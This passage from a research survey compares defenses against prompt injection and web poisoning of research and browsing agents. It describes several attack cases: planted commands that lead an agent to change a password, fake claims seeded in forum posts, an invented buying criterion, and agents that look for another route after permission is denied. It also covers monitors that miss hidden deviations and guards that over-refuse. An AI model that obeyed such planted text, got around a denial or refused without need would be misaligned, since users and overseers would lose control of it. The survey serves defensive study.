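For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. In the banking tasks, V was 0.66 with reasoning, and the share of the outcome that was fixed rose to 0.78 after 30% of the reasoning, 0.84 after half and 0.87 after 70%. The decision forms gradually, so a monitor has some chance to intervene before it is final.

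Using that chance requires a good monitor. The researchers gave each monitor pairs of runs from the same starting point, one where the agent obeyed and one where it resisted, and measured how often the monitor rated the first as riskier. In the banking tasks, the best possible score after 30% of the reasoning was about 0.78, while guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.50, and DeepSeek V4 Flash without reasoning scored 0.53. Stronger monitors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, usually came close to the best possible score.

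In the banking tasks, the strong monitors scored above 0.8 only after reading 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and the median run had 1,432 at this step. A fast model can write the remaining 400 or so tokens in a few seconds, so the time available is short. In the Slack tasks, the strong monitors reached 0.77 to 0.78 earlier, after 256 of about 834 tokens.

Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't always help, though. In one run, the agent reasoned that the user's message was unclear and never mentioned the planted instruction, but then followed it and changed the account password. All six monitors that read the reasoning rated the run as safe. A different monitor had the agent continue four times from the same point, judged the actions it took, and rated an attack as almost certain. With GPT-5 as the judge, this lookahead method came within 0.04 of the best possible score throughout, but each check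 needs four extra continuations. If the harm may come several turns later, the method also needs a safe copy of the services the agent uses.

GPT-5 and Claude scored 0.97 to 1.00 when they judged the actual call. Jia, Liu and colleagues point out that this leaves no lead time, but a check just before sending can still keep the email from reaching the stranger. An earlier warning mainly avoids wasted work and gives the agent a chance to return to the user's task.

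These numbers may not carry over to stronger agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only about half of the outcome was determined at reading time, even without reasoning. Reasoning also affected models differently, cutting Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 42% to 32% but raising Gemini's from 62% to 80%.

### Checking citations in a report

The most common automatic check on a finished report is citation verification. It splits the report into claims, opens the page cited for each one, and has a model score how well the page supports the claim. It then flags the claims with low scores.

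Many reports need this check even when nobody has attacked them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the linked page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The paper also found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated, so a verifier should first check that the page exists. It should also check what the page says, because *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to relevant pages can hide factual errors and give readers a false sense of trust.

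The verifier also makes mistakes, and a different verifier can have a different error rate on the same report. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) therefore sets the cutoff for the verifier's scores using examples that people have labeled. Suppose these include 99 unsupported citations. In a standard version of the method, the developer sorts them by score, from low to high, and takes the 90th score as the cutoff. A new unsupported citation will then fall at or below the cutoff, and be flagged, at least 90% of the time, provided that it comes from the same kind of reports as the labeled ones. The method does not limit false alarms, so a poor verifier can meet the target only by flagging many good citations as well.

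In an agent with several subagents, the error may arise before the report is written. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence of a report with the plan, the subagents' notes and the list of verified sources. If a subagent's note records 30 hours for the Corvane as a forum member's claim, but the report presents it as the result of independent tests, comparing the two would reveal the change. If the note already contained that mistake, the report would match it, and only a comparison with the original page would reveal the error.

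Citation verification checks whether the cited page makes a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a claim planted in the forum thread passes if the report cites it accurately. The planted claim may score better than genuine findings, because the agent can copy it from one sentence, while a fair summary of several battery tests may not closely match any single page. An overall similarity check wouldn't help either, since poisoned reports look much like clean ones. Some systems, such as DeepResearchGuard, add a broader guard on the finished report.

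Testing whether a claim is true requires evidence from outside the cited page. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) includes a verifier that searches the open web for each page's central claim. It looks for the claim's numbers, dates and studies, and checks that the named institution or publisher is real. The verifier may call a claim false only if neither the model's memory nor a web search supports it, and it leans toward a verdict of "real" when it finds a source that materially supports the claim.

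This would work fairly well on the seller's false recall, because manufacturers and safety agencies publish recalls, and a search that finds none is good evidence against the claim. The fridge test is harder to check because nobody keeps an official record of how long the Corvane runs a fridge. An auditor that deleted every uncorroborated claim might remove the hobbyist's 11-hour figure along with the seller's 30-hour one. It could instead require the report to give both figures and state that one comes from an anonymous forum reply and the other from a documented test, so the brother can judge for himself.

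## What false alarms cost

Almost every page an agent reads is harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. The rarer planted text is, the more false alarms there are for each real one.

### How rare planted instructions are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of planted commands and found them on 20,350 pages. After checking the matches, partly by hand, they confirmed instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million addresses searched. Visitors had added the text on only 127 of those pages, in places such as forum comments, where the Corvane's seller would put it. Site operators had added about 80% of the instructions.

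For *AI Threats in the Wild* (2026), Google searched the same archive, which holds 2 to 3 billion pages in each monthly edition. The paper reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no count, so the increase doesn't show how common these pages are. Google put pranks, product promotion and notices that deter AI agents in other categories, while Khodayari and colleagues counted instructions regardless of motive. Of the 11,722 pages in their full collection, which includes pages found through two other search services, 1,257 had text meant to promote something and only ten had text meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions from a model.

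Eight per million is a lower bound. A phrase list misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, text inside images, and pages that show their instructions only to AI agents. It also misses any manipulation that contains no instructions, including the seller's false claims. Agents also don't read a random sample of the web. Planted instructions were rarer on the most popular sites but more common on shopping and job sites, even fairly popular ones. An agent comparing power stations may therefore encounter a rate above 8 per million, but neither study measured the rate among pages that agents retrieve.

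### Why most alarms are false

Let p be the share of pages with planted text, r the share of those pages that a filter detects, and f its false-positive rate. A random page produces a real alarm with probability p × r and a false one with probability (1 − p) × f. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose 0.1% of pages contain planted text, which is more than 100 times the measured rate. The filter detects 90% of those pages and flags 1% of clean pages. Out of 100,000 pages, 100 contain planted text and the filter catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean pages, so 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

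A filter that caught every planted page would raise that share only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The table shows the share of alarms that are real, with detection held at 90%:

| Share of pages with planted text | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in many test sets | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 8 per million | 0.07% | 0.7% |

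If 8 in every million pages are malicious, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 1,400 false alarms for each real one. For half its alarms to be real, its false-positive rate would have to be about 7 per million. Showing that a filter's rate is that low would take roughly 400,000 clean pages with no false alarms, and the BrowseSafe++ benchmark has about 39,000.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this problem. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses entries from a public contest to attack an email assistant. In the contest's second phase, 0.337% of entries fully succeeded. A program that always predicted failure would be 99.7% accurate on those entries but would miss every successful attack.

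An alarm that is right only 8% of the time can still be worth acting on, because a flagged page has a 1 in 12 chance of containing planted text, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the alarm. Discarding the page makes sense if reading a planted page would do more than about 11 times as much harm as losing a clean one. That is probably true for an agent that can send email, and less clear for one that only writes reports. Discarding the page also prevents less harm if the agent would have ignored the planted text anyway. When Khodayari and colleagues had models summarize pages with real planted instructions, the commercial closed models followed the instructions in only 5 of 800 trials. Those instructions were mostly crude, and targeted attacks may work much better.

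### Alarms in a clean run

A run with many pages gives a filter many chances to err, just as a long page does. If its errors on different pages are independent, it passes n clean pages with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a filter has a 1% false-positive rate, a run that reads 20 clean pages has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of at least one false alarm. With 100 pages, the chance is 63%. To keep false alarms below 5% of clean 20-page runs, a filter needs a false-positive rate of about 0.26% or less.

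The independence assumption is doubtful because pages on the same subject share vocabulary and layout. If errors cluster, fewer runs have a false alarm, but those runs lose more pages. The average is still n × f falsely flagged pages per run, which here is one page in every five runs. In the extreme case, the filter would flag all 20 pages in 1% of runs and none in the rest, and a run researching prompt injection could easily be in that 1%.

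### Honest pages that look like attacks

When Google searched for common injection phrases, most matches came from harmless material, such as research papers, educational posts and security articles about the attacks. Khodayari and colleagues had to filter out tutorials, documentation, code examples and news. Of the 999 sites with a matching phrase, 714 had no confirmed injection.

Trained detectors can make the same mistake. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a test for it called NotInject, and the detector now known as PIGuard. To build the test, Li and Liu found words that rank much higher in attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore", and removed irrelevant ones with the help of a language model and three human raters. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences with one, two or three of the remaining words, and people checked the results. One of the 339 sentences asks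 whether the user can ignore a warning in some code.

| Detector | Flagged in NotInject | Flagged in other harmless text | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 43.4% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 20.9% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 71.7% |

Llama Guard 3 does well on NotInject largely because it flags very little, so the first column is informative only alongside the last. Prompt Guard's result also depends on the test, since *PromptShield* found that Prompt Guard flagged only about 3% of harmless inputs.

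Reducing false alarms doesn't always mean missing more attacks. PIGuard was trained to flag trigger words no more often than other harmless text, and it does so. Li and Liu fed an early version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the miss rate fell slightly, from 24.1% to 22.6%.

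Some newer guards still flag harmless text because it contains trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false-positive rate of the Granite guard rose from 1.8% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% on those with three. The paper's own guard flagged none of these sentences, but it is a general safety filter, like Llama Guard, and its low false-positive rate doesn't show that it can catch injections.

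Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, took a different approach. Their detector, AEGIS, looks for the pattern that commands leave in a model's activations and combines the evidence from several layers, so that one noisy layer is less likely to cause a false alarm. For a simple vote among L layers, each with a false-positive rate of at most β, they bound the combined rate with a formula like MELON's:

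exp(−2L × (q − β)²)

where q is the share of layers that must agree. It too assumes independent errors, and it is weak when there are few layers. With three layers, two required votes and a 10% error rate per layer, it comes to about 15%, which is worse than one layer alone. The true rate could be much lower.

In the main experiment, AEGIS flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs according to the results table, but 0.29% according to the text. Its rates on two other models were between 1.2% and 7.8%, which makes 2.9% more plausible. The ten rival detectors flagged between 0.6% and 93%. PIShield, one of the worst at 82%, was trained on only 200 examples instead of its usual 20,000 or so, and the researchers acknowledge that it nearly matches AEGIS when trained on the full set.

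The paper's harmless inputs came from ordinary tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection, and none were deliberately written to look suspicious. PIGuard flagged 2.4% of these inputs, compared with 12.7% of NotInject. A detector's false-positive rate therefore depends on the kind of text tested, and AEGIS's rate gives little indication of whether it would flag a security article.

Pages with real instructions cause even more trouble than pages with suspicious words. Every task in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark on which CaMeL completed no tasks, depends on at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. With GPT-4o as the agent and no attacks, utility fell from 53% to 10% with PIGuard and to zero with ProtectAI's detector. Hao Li led the work on both PIGuard and AgentDyn, so PIGuard's low score doesn't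 come from a rival's test. The benchmark is close to the worst case, though, because its tasks can't be completed without those instructions, while a research agent can usually finish without any one page.

Some honest pages contain instructions to AI systems. Many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed ask AI crawlers not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, or try to expose bots that fill in forms. A shop might add such a notice to every product page. A detector that flags the notice is right by most definitions, but the agent still loses the shop's prices.

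### The same mistake at different stages

A filter that discards a clean page loses evidence. Losing one of a dozen shop pages that copy the same specification sheet hardly matters, but losing the hobbyist's blog removes the only documented test of the Corvane. Even a correct alarm can lose evidence. On AgentDyn, Prompt Guard 2 did not reduce utility when there were no attacks. Under attack, the agent completed only 21% of its tasks with the filter, compared with 56% without a defense, because the filter discarded useful information along with the planted text.

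A cleaner removes only part of a page, but this can change the meaning of what remains. Suppose the hobbyist writes, "The maker claims 30 hours. Ignore that figure, because my fridge ran for 11." If the cleaner deletes the second sentence, the maker's claim goes uncorrected. The agent has no sign that anything is missing, whereas software can report a discarded page.

A false alarm on an action can end the task. The agent can replace a blocked page with another search result, but it can't replace the email to the brother. The agent may also try to get around the block. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software practitioners whose agents look for another route after a user denies permission, so one mistaken block could lead to several more requests.

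### Asking the user

Instead of blocking an action, the software can show the user an approval request, but this only works if she reads it. Suppose she runs five 20-page tasks a day and gets a request for every alarm from the 1% filter. About one request a day will be false. If 0.1% of pages contain planted text, a real one will arrive about every 11 days. At the measured rate of 8 pages per million, a real one will arrive about once in four years, and she will probably have stopped reading the requests by then.

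In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people judge such requests. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How the software handled permission | Average number of requests | Share of overreaching requests that people approved |
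|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18 | 40% |
| Let a model choose which actions to ask about | 10 | 46% |
| Follow rules the user set in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

Participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds doing so, or about eight seconds per action. The model in the second row sent the user all seven overreaching actions and only three that the task required. Seven of its ten requests were justified, a far better ratio than a page filter is likely to achieve. People still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions. In the last group, participants mostly set their rules to "ask", so the rules settled few decisions in advance.

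The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so they can't show whether people grow careless over months. The groups with fewer approval requests were no stricter. Nobody's money was at stake, and some participants may have liked the extra help. Most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. The experiment also had no planted text. It does show that human approval can let through actions the user didn't ask for, even when most of the approval requests deserve attention.

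In *Let the Agent Do It?*, people who use agents at work described fatigue. They said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests, and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. The reports cover only cases of damage, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

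In 31 of the 290 reports, the request didn't give the user enough information to decide, for example because it showed a command but not the files it would change. The power-station user would face the same problem if the software only asked whether to send the email, since she did ask for one. If the request also showed the extra recipient and the forum reply that supplied the address, she would have a reason to refuse.

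## Experiments that tested several stages of one pipeline

Most of the results so far come from tests of one defense at a time, each with its own agent, tasks and attacks, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to focus on the pages, the plan or the finished report. Luo and colleagues surveyed 34 security studies of research agents, search agents and similar systems. Only five involved three or more stages of the pipeline, and only 14 tested any defense. A few experiments do compare several stages in one setup.

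### DeepResearchGuard's four guards

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepResearchGuard, which adds a checking model at four points in a deep-research agent. The input guard checks the user's request, the plan guard the research plan, the research guard the sources, and the output guard the finished report.

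Three of the guards work in much the same way. Each looks up similar past cases, assigns the text to a category such as hate speech or misinformation, and rates its severity from 0 to 3. A severity of 3 normally ends the run. At 1 or 2, a language model rewrites the text and the run continues. If a guard's confidence in its verdict is too low, it asks the user to decide.

The research guard uses fixed rules to flag suspicious web addresses. One rule flags any address longer than about 54 characters, which would include many ordinary news articles. A language model then judges whether the source's content is harmful and scores its helpfulness, authority and timeliness. A flagged source gets the lowest score, but the guard still passes it to the model that writes the report. This design is closer to source reputation scoring than to retrieval-time filtering.

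Huang and colleagues added the guards in order to an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini:

| Guards in use | Defense success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Input | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Input and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Input, plan and research | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

The input guard, which screens the user's own request, accounts for 12.7 of the 21.3 points. The benchmark has 828 requests, and a guard is supposed to catch 628 of them, including requests for hateful or criminal material. An agent that refuses those could still obey a command in the camping-forum thread, so a developer can learn almost nothing from the 12.7-point gain about defending against planted web pages.

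The scoring also favors the guarded agent. An unguarded agent gets credit only for refusing a bad request, while a guarded agent also gets credit if its guard revises the request. About a fifth of the 628 requests are bad only because they contain typos, noise or broken formatting. If the unguarded agent writes a good report despite these flaws, the benchmark counts this as a failed defense.

The over-refusal column probably understates the false alarms. It is supposed to show the share of the benchmark's 200 safe requests that the system wrongly blocks. However, the paper's rates, given to two decimal places, all match whole numbers out of 830 rather than 200, so Huang and colleagues seem to have divided by roughly the whole benchmark. If so, the agent with all four guards blocked about 54 safe requests, or 27% of them. The same correction would raise its defense success to about 71%.

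Huang and colleagues tested the research guard more directly by having a language model replace some of the sources in 50 extra cases with poisoned ones. Depending on the model, the guard found at least one poisoned source in only 12% (o4-mini) to 35% (GPT-5) of cases. The output guard missed 41% to 61% of harmful reports, although it rarely flagged a harmless one.

The order of the guards also affects how much each one appears to contribute. The plan guard receives only the problems that the input guard missed, so its 3.4 points measure what it adds to an agent that already has an input guard. On its own, it might have caught many of the requests that the input guard blocked and appeared much more useful. Separating the contributions would require testing all 16 combinations of guards.

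Switching the guard model to GPT-5 raised defense success from 53.7% to 62.5%, a gain about as large as those from the plan, research and output guards combined.

### An invented buying criterion

Luo and colleagues' own experiment is much closer to the power-station task. They built a small offline web covering 20 kinds of product, including portable power stations, and invented five models of each so that the agent couldn't answer from memory. Every model had fixed scores on four ordinary buying criteria. For each kind of product, the correct recommendation was the model that led on three of the criteria, and the attacker promoted the model that ranked third.

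For each kind of product, a language model wrote 18 honest pages, such as reviews, forum threads and buying guides. In a second version, only six honest pages covered the product, as might happen with an obscure one. The attacker could add three pages on three new sites but didn't know what the agent would search for.

The agent began with three queries. After each round of reading, it took notes on each source and wrote two or three follow-up queries. After three rounds of searching, it wrote a cited report of 300 to 500 words with a ranking and a top pick. It ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3, with extended reasoning turned off. The experiment took 3,520 runs, including the defense tests.

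The researchers compared three attacks. In one, the pages praised the attacker's product as the best overall. In another, the same pages also contained a command to AI assistants. In the third, which Luo and colleagues call agenda seeding, the pages introduced an invented buying criterion and reported that the attacker's product did very well on it. They contained no command and didn't call the product the best overall. The table shows how often the report put the attacker's product first:

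| Attacker's pages | 18 honest pages | 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Praise | 0% | 6% |
| Praise and a command | 5% | 1% |
| Invented criterion | 16% | 28% |

Praise failed even though the agent read the attacker's pages in every run and nearly always cited them. Most of the other pages disagreed, and the agent followed those pages instead. Honest pages don't contradict an invented criterion because none of them mention it. Similarly, the honest pages about the rival didn't contradict the seller's false claim of a recall.

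In one run on power stations, Kimi-K3 searched for an invented measure of output stability, read the attacker's results, and recommended a power station that led on none of the four real criteria. Follow-up searches like this one made the attack stronger. When Qwen and DeepSeek agents could search only once, the attack's success rate on the larger collection fell from 12.5% to 6.2%.

When there were few honest pages, the attack succeeded in 47.5% of Qwen's runs, 30% of Kimi's and 7.5% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek mentioned the invented criterion in every report, so counting mentions would have made it look like the most vulnerable of the three, but the criterion seldom decided its ranking.

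The experiment shows that the attack is possible and compares several defenses under the same conditions. Its percentages don't predict how often the attack would work on a commercial product, because the honest web was tiny and written by one model, the search engine matched keywords, and the agent was simple.

### Four defenses against the invented criterion

Luo and colleagues tested each defense separately, with Qwen and DeepSeek and at both collection sizes. Each figure in the table is based on 160 runs.

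| Defense | Attacker's product first | Correct pick under attack | Correct pick without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Verification prompting | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

**Injection detection** is retrieval-time filtering, here by a prompted language model. It flagged every page with a command and no honest pages, but it missed all the pages with the invented criterion. Those pages contain no commands, so they fall outside the detector's definition of an injection. Detection increased token use per run by 69% without affecting this attack.

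**Query anchoring** is meant to keep the agent from wandering away from the user's question. The system turns the original question and each follow-up query into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, u and v, and calculates

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The filter drops any query whose similarity is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 90% of follow-up queries in clean runs would pass. The filter removed 39% of the queries about the invented criterion and 9% of ordinary ones. The share of runs with at least one search for the criterion fell from 76% to 54%, but the attacker's product came first just as often.

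One reason is that a question about an odd buying criterion is still a question about the product, so the two groups of queries overlap. A threshold high enough to catch most of the attacker's queries would also remove many good ones. The other reason is that the agent often found the attacker's measurements in its first round of searches, before there were any follow-up queries to drop. This happened in 82% of runs on the smaller collection, counting all three models together.

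FORGE's query anchoring did much better, roughly halving the share of planted claims in reports, but the two defenses have little in common besides the name. FORGE reminded the planner of the user's question, while Luo and colleagues removed queries after the planner had written them. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a report can contain fewer planted claims and still recommend the wrong product. Luo and colleagues' newer result shows that a similarity cutoff is a poor way to keep research on track, but it doesn't show that reminding the planner is useless.

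**Verification prompting** tells the agent to cross-check its sources, to distrust measures and rankings that only a few sources report, and to base conclusions on claims that several independent sources support. It was the only defense that cut the attack's success rate by more than half. In a smaller test of 20 runs with Kimi-K3, the rate fell from 30% to zero.

However, the agent also declined to answer more often, giving no top pick in 12.5% of clean runs and 22.5% of attacked ones. It therefore made fewer correct recommendations with the defense than without it, whether or not there was an attack. A shopper may well prefer no recommendation to a bad one, but whether the defense is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If attackers targeted one question in a hundred, then over 10,000 questions, at the measured rates, verification prompting would prevent about 11 recommendations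 of the attacker's product and lose nearly 1,400 correct ones.

**Provenance tagging** records why the agent searched for a page. If a follow-up query relies on a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the system labels the pages that the agent first finds through that query. The agent may read these pages, but they shouldn't determine its conclusion. This is sound because finding three pages about an unfamiliar term by searching for it doesn't independently confirm that the term matters.

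Provenance tagging prevented eight of the 32 successful attacks, caused no new ones, and did not lose any correct answers in clean runs. Its effect was small because the labels appeared in only 21% of attacked runs. When the attacker mentioned the criterion on a second site, the attack success rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%, which could easily be chance. The check would be stronger if it used information about who published each page and when the concept first appeared.

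### Where web agents stop an attack

These experiments added defenses to an existing agent. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at where ordinary web agents already stop attacks. A harness is the software around a language model that shows it web pages, keeps track of the plan and turns its decisions into clicks. The researchers combined six open-source harnesses with seven models and tested them on 345 tasks with malicious or deceptive web pages and on 160 harmful requests from users.

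The researchers paired each attack with a harmless version in which the user openly asked for the same interaction. If the attack failed and the agent couldn't do the harmless version either, they excluded the attack from the results to avoid counting the "security by incompetence" seen on WASP as a defense.

The researchers also read the agents' logs, with help from GPT-4o, to find the stage at which each failed attack had stopped for good. For each stage, they calculated

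stopping rate = attacks stopped at this stage / attacks not already stopped at an earlier stage

The rates for attacks through web pages were:

| Harness | Reading the page | Planning | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 10.2% | 35.0% | 1.6% |
| Browser Use, text | 18.9% | 44.3% | 0% |
| Browser Use, screenshots | 10.0% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Agent-E | 79.0% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 15.4% | 78.2% | 0% |
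| Skyvern 2.0 | 11.8% | 51.4% | 4.1% |

Each column counts only the attacks still in progress, so Agent-E's 10.7% for planning is a share of the 21% that got past reading, or about 2% of all attacks. Its planner may have had few easy attacks left to stop.

Agent-E and Skyvern 1.0 stopped attacks at different stages. Agent-E extracts the text and page elements relevant to the task and often detects suspicious content at that stage. Skyvern 1.0 processes more of the page but repeatedly compares its plan with the user's request.

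Wu and colleagues changed these features and reran 100 of the web attacks with GPT-4o as the model:

| Change | Stage | Stopping rate before | Stopping rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show Agent-E every element on the page | Reading | 56.9% | 50.7% |
| Remove the reminder of the user's goal from Skyvern 1.0 | Planning | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Give Agent-E's planner the user's original request | Planning | 19.4% | 43.6% |

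Filtering the page made a modest difference, so it explains only a small part of Agent-E's high rate. Reminding the planner of the user's goal made a larger difference. Agent-E's planner normally worked from another model's summary, and a command from a web page could enter that summary and look like part of the assignment. The reminder is easy to add because the software already has the user's request. This result is also consistent with FORGE's.

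The harnesses with zeros in the last column turned the plan directly into browser commands without judging whether it was safe, so their results don't show that checking actions is useless. SeeAct and Skyvern 2.0 used a language model for this step, and it occasionally refused, but neither included a deliberate safety check. Programs that compare recipients or payment details with trusted records do far more checking than these agents did.

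Some pages caused harm without a planted instruction. For example, a course-selection form might include a field for a credit card number. With such pages, SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50% of injection tasks, compared with 49% when the page contained a planted instruction. Judging by the logs, the model sometimes seems to detect an obvious command but treat an extra field as part of the task.

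In another case, Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that had a field for a card number. It first left the field blank, as its instructions required. But it didn't detect that the form had gone through, so it kept trying, and after several attempts it decided that the field was necessary and filled it in. A fixed rule against entering card numbers would have kept the field blank on every attempt.

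The harness mattered about as much as the model. With GPT-4o, Agent-E resisted 84% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 43%, counting harmful user requests as attacks. Across all the models, Agent-E could do 61% of the tasks and Skyvern could do 85%. The harmless twins keep this difference from directly inflating Agent-E's security score, but a user would still notice that Agent-E can do fewer tasks.

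### INFUSE and four kinds of defense

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a computer's command line for jobs such as fixing programs and organizing files. The researchers planted commands in file contents, file names, terminal output and similar places. Across 19 models without defenses, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, as judged by a language model. The agent often finished the user's work as well. GPT-5, for example, completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs, although the attacker succeeded in 26%.

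For the defense tests, they used five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which the agents were especially vulnerable. The undefended rate on this subset was 58.2%. They compared four kinds of defense:

- **Instruction hardening** adds explicit warnings to the agent's instructions against obeying commands it finds in outside content.
- **Delimiters** wrap everything the agent reads in labels that show where it came from.
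- **Input rewriting** paraphrases the text before the agent reads it, in the hope of breaking up planted commands.
- **Guard models** are separate classifiers that look for unsafe text.

| Defense | Average attack success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | |
| Instruction hardening | 14.3% | −43.9 points |
| Delimiters | 25.7% | −32.5 points |
| Input rewriting | 41.9% | −16.3 points |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% | −14.4 points |
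| Llama Guard | 44.0% | −14.2 points |

Rewriting made two models slightly more vulnerable, by 2.5 and 4.9 points. A paraphrase that preserves a page's meaning may also preserve a command in it, possibly in clearer wording.

Qwen Guard and Llama Guard had weak results, but they classify harmful content in conversations, and a command to change a configuration file may not fall into that category. Detectors trained on planted commands, such as WARD and BrowseSafe, could do much better. This comparison didn't include them, so the guard models' results shouldn't be generalized to all injection detectors.

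The side effects of instruction hardening varied widely by model. Task completion rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Delimiters lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. A developer would have to measure the effect on the model they use.

Adding instructions was the strongest defense here and in the test of the invented criterion. It is also the easiest to install, so it's worth trying early. But Nguyen and colleagues used fixed attacks, so the 14.3% only measures how well a warning works against attackers who haven't adapted to it.

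The rows in this comparison don't cover quite the same attacks, because the researchers tested hardening, delimiters and rewriting on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models. GPT-4o-mini judged which attacks had succeeded, and a check against human labels showed that it tended to miss some, so the true success rates may be higher. Judging errors probably don't fully explain the large gap between hardening and the guard models.

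Nguyen and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded in their simple test harness and replayed them against the same models in two coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of the 456 attacks (22%) worked again. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because the researchers replayed only attacks that had already succeeded once. The rest supports Wu and colleagues' finding that a model's vulnerability depends heavily on the software around it. An attack success rate from one agent is therefore a poor estimate for another, even when both run on the same model.

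### Which figures can be compared

The table lists the main results by stage. "Success" means attack success.

| Stage | Defense and experiment | Threat | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Input guard, Huang and colleagues | Harmful or badly formed requests | Defense success rose from 32.4% to 45.1% | Over-refusal fell from 13.7% to 6.4% |
| Source screening | Research guard, Huang and colleagues | Poisoned sources | Found at least one in 12% to 35% of cases | False alarms not reported |
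| Fetched page | Injection detection, Luo and colleagues | Commands | Success fell from 3.1% to 0% | 69% more tokens |
| Fetched page | Injection detection, Luo and colleagues | Invented criterion | Success stayed at 20% | 69% more tokens |
| Fetched page | Guard models, Nguyen and colleagues | Commands in files and terminal output | Success fell from 58.2% to about 44% | Varies by model |
| Planning | Query anchoring, Luo and colleagues | Invented criterion | Success stayed at 20% | Dropped 9% of ordinary follow-up queries |
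| Planning | Goal reminder in Skyvern 1.0, Wu and colleagues | Commands and deceptive pages | Stopped 70.7% of remaining attacks, compared with 54.1% without it | Not reported |
| Reading and synthesis | Instruction hardening, Nguyen and colleagues | Commands in files and terminal output | Success fell from 58.2% to 14.3% | From 16.9 points lower task completion to 42.4 points higher |
| Synthesis | Verification prompting, Luo and colleagues | Invented criterion | Success fell from 20% to 8.8% | Correct picks in clean runs fell from 100% to 86.2% |
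| Synthesis | Provenance tagging, Luo and colleagues | Invented criterion | Success fell from 20% to 15% | No correct picks lost in clean runs |
| Finished report | Output guard, Huang and colleagues | Harmful reports | Missed 41% to 61% | Flagged 0% to 6% of harmless reports |

Luo and colleagues' four defenses allow the fairest comparison because they were tested against the same attack, with the same agent and products. The INFUSE defenses are roughly comparable with one another, apart from the missing tasks. DeepResearchGuard's results show what each guard contributed when the guards were added in one particular order, but they can't be used to rank the guards.

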